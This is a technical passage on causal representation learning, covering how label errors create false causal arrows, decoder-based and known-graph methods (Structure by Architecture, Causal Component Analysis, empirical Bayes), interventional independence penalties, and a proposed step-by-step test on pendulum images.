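The graph brought no benefit when all the labels were used. With 1% of them, knowing which variables were related helped, but knowing the direction of the arrows added only 0.4 points, very little for an average of three seeds. A practitioner who only needs a classifier may therefore not need arrows. Direction mattered more for the images. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed whether a patient had an effusion, the apparent age moved by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method and 3.8 with the causal one. It moved by 3.5 years with the deterministic method, which holds age fixed, so most of the 3.8 is probably measurement error.

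### When the labels are wrong

Random labelling errors can create false arrows. In the earlier example, the lamp affects the dial only through the shadow. Suppose all three variables have variance 1, and the arrows from lamp to shadow and from shadow to dial each have a strength of 0.8. Without labelling errors, a regression of the dial on the lamp and the shadow gives the lamp a weight of 0 and the shadow a weight of 0.8.

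If the shadow's label contains random error with variance 0.25, the same regression gives the lamp a weight of 0.26 and the shadow only 0.47. The lamp's position helps predict where the shadow really was, so the lamp appears to affect the dial directly. More labels of the same quality won't remove this false arrow from the lamp to the dial. A graph that excludes the arrow keeps the lamp out of the dial's equation, but the shadow's estimated weight is still too low, at 0.64.

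Random label errors do little harm to VAE codes trained to predict the labels from photographs. Fitting the causal arrows to these codes is therefore safer than fitting them to the raw labels, which CausalVAE uses first.

Records of interventions can contain errors too. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) tested the effect of wrongly marking untouched factors as targets. Their estimates of the factors got gradually worse as the probability of this error increased. They did not report results for the opposite error, where a real intervention is missing from the record.

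### Structure in the decoder alone

The least demanding built-in structure needs no labels, graph or interventions. In *Structure by Architecture*, Leeb, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2020) divided an autoencoder's codes into segments and fed each segment into the decoder at a different depth, where it rescales and shifts the features that earlier layers have computed. Segments fed in early pass through many layers and tend to control complicated attributes such as shape, while those fed in late pass through few and tend to control colour.

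With 12 segments of one code each, the model reached a DCI disentanglement score of 0.999. A ladder VAE, which also introduces its codes at different depths, scored 0.829. The new model's score fell to 0.815 with two codes per segment and 0.693 with three.

The new architecture also reconstructed pictures better than an ordinary VAE, but most of that advantage probably comes from dropping the KL term. In a fairer comparison, with a model that also had no KL term but received all the codes at every depth, Leeb and colleagues found that dividing the codes could make reconstructions slightly worse. Without the KL term, one can't generate pictures by drawing codes from a prior, so they recombined code segments from 128 stored pictures instead.

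Adding a graph has mixed effects on picture quality. Ibrahim and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones. With 1% of labels, the causal method did worse than the deterministic method on new pictures (3.31 against 2.28) but slightly better on edited versions of real pictures (1.73 against 1.82).

The order of segments is not a causal order. Leeb and colleagues designed the decoder so that it could contain an SCM, with the codes as noise terms, but they acknowledge that without supervision the learned SCM need not match the true one. The two can differ even when the DCI score is high.

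### A known graph with unknown codes

Domain experts often know how the factors affect one another but can't measure them. Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Component Analysis*, study this case. Their method takes the graph as given and learns the codes from several data sets, each with a record of which factor somebody intervened on. If $g$ is the encoder, $z=g(x)$, and $t$ is the target in data set $k$, the log-likelihood is

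$$\log p^k(x)=\log|\det J_g(x)|+\log\tilde p_t(z_t)+\sum_{i\neq t}\log p_i\big(z_i\,|\,z_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}\big).$$

The first term accounts for how the encoder stretches space. The second term uses the target's new distribution. The sum keeps the ordinary equation for every other factor $i$, whose direct causes are $\mathrm{pa}(i)$. The same encoder has to fit every data set.

Liang and colleagues prove that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention per factor determine each code up to rescaling. Each intervention must change the slope of its target's log density almost everywhere. If the old and new distributions coincide in some region, one can twist the codes there without affecting the fit.

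Even when the graph is known, the codes are identifiable up to order and rescaling only if every factor with causes has an intervention. The pendulum scene therefore requires interventions on both the shadow's position and its length. With a known graph and known targets, one intervention per factor is enough for nonlinear mixing, whereas the results for unknown graphs that Chen and colleagues cite use two.

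The experiments used synthetic data and normalizing flows with as many measurements as factors. A model that wrongly assumed no arrows between the factors recovered them less accurately. This gap grew as the factors became more dependent, so the graph is most useful when dependence is strong.

Wu and colleagues also assume a known graph and known targets, but they focus on estimating the factors from limited, noisy data. They use an empirical-Bayes method, which learns from the whole data set how far to correct each measurement. For a measurement $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and density $f$, the best estimate of the underlying value is

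$$y+\sigma^2\frac{d}{dy}\log f(y).$$

If the factor has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, this corrects a measurement of 2 to 1.6. The graph makes the slope easier to estimate, because the method lets each factor's correction depend only on that factor, its direct causes and whether it was a target. The algorithm alternates between correcting the factors and updating a linear mixing matrix.

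In simulations with a chain of four factors, the true graph and a graph containing every arrow that the causal order allows gave the best estimates. Wu and colleagues then used real measurements of 11 proteins as the true factors and artificially mixed them into 100 measurements. Their method had about half the median error of PCA. But a version that ignored the interventions remained competitive, perhaps because the experiments targeted only six of the proteins. Most of the improvement on these data seems to come from the correction for noise rather than causal knowledge.

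### Enforcing the independence that an intervention creates

A perfect intervention on the shadow makes it independent of the lamp, and one can train a network to respect this. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{pred}+\lambda_{dep}\mathcal{L}_{dep}+\lambda_{self}\mathcal{L}_{self}.$$

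The first term is the error in predicting labels. The second penalises dependence between the features for the target and those for its causes, but only on interventional data, because the dependence is real in other data. The third encourages each set of features to stay informative about its own label, because the network could otherwise achieve independence by learning irrelevant features.

One test of the method used points arranged like a windmill, where one binary variable determines the blade and another determines the distance from the centre. Normally the two variables are equal, so a network can use the distance to guess the blade. An intervention sets the distance at random. When half of the training data came from interventions, the method predicted the blade with 87.9% accuracy under intervention, compared with 76.9% for standard training.

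The benefit depends on having plenty of interventional data. In a system with five variables, the method raised accuracy for one variable from 79.7% to 95.4% when half of the data came from interventions, but brought no clear improvement when only 10% did. Sreekumar and Boddeti trained networks without decoders, so we can't infer from their results how the penalty would affect a VAE's reconstructions.

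A less demanding combination leaves the VAE unchanged and corrects its codes afterwards, as Träuble and colleagues did with a linear regression on 100 labelled pictures. One could then fit causal equations to the corrected codes, convert the results back to the VAE's own codes and use the original decoder. This avoids retraining, but it can't restore information that the encoder has discarded, and the causal directions in the equations would still need support from interventions.

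### A test on the pendulum pictures

The pendulum scene is simple enough that one could combine the approaches fully, with interventions in the training data and post-hoc tests. The numbers below are illustrative, but anyone running the test should set such numbers in advance.

1. *State the claim.* Code 4 matches the shadow's length up to rescaling, and the model predicts the average result of setting the lamp and the shadow's length together. "Matches" could mean a rank correlation of at least 0.99 in pictures where all four factors vary independently, and a lower value would refute the claim. Independent variation matters here, because correlated factors can make a mixed code look almost perfect.

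2. *Choose the data.* The original pictures are unsuitable because the lamp and pendulum determine the shadow exactly. Render new ones with independent noise in the shadow's position and length. Make one ordinary data set and four more in which the computer sets one factor at random, ignoring its causes, and record which factor it set. Then train a separate network with labels to recover the length. If even this network fails on new pictures, for example because shadows run out of the frame, the claim is untenable.

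3. *Train several seeds.* Train ten VAEs with the known graph in the prior, replacing the target's equation in each intervention data set as Liang and colleagues do. Their theorem assumes as many measurements as factors, so it motivates this design but does not guarantee success. If two runs fit new pictures equally well but code 4 in one is not a monotonic function of code 4 in the other, at least one of them fails the claim.

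4. *Run calibrated sweeps.* Check that the model reconstructs pictures accurately, then move each code through its normal range. If code 4 has no effect, the claim is false. The lamp's code provides a stricter test. With code 4 fixed, sweeping the lamp's code should leave the shadow's length unchanged. If code 4 contains half the lamp's position, raising the lamp by 1 will shorten the shadow by 0.5.

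5. *Test exclusivity.* Label all four factors in a subset of new pictures and run the T-MEX tests on code 4. It should depend on the length alone. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, a correct code has an expected score of at most $3\times0.05+0.1=0.25$. An average well above this over 20 fresh subsets would refute an exact match. It is worth measuring the size of any leak as well.

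6. *Predict a held-out intervention.* No training picture shows the lamp and the shadow's length set together. Use the labelled subset to convert centimetres into values of code 4, record the model's predictions, and only then render the scenes. The length should take the chosen value, the shadow's position should follow the lamp, and the pendulum should stay where it was. An average error above the agreed tolerance in any of these would refute the claim. Run the same test on a copy of the model with its arrows removed, which will leave the shadow's position unchanged when the lamp moves. If that copy predicts the new scenes equally well, the test was too weak to support the arrows.
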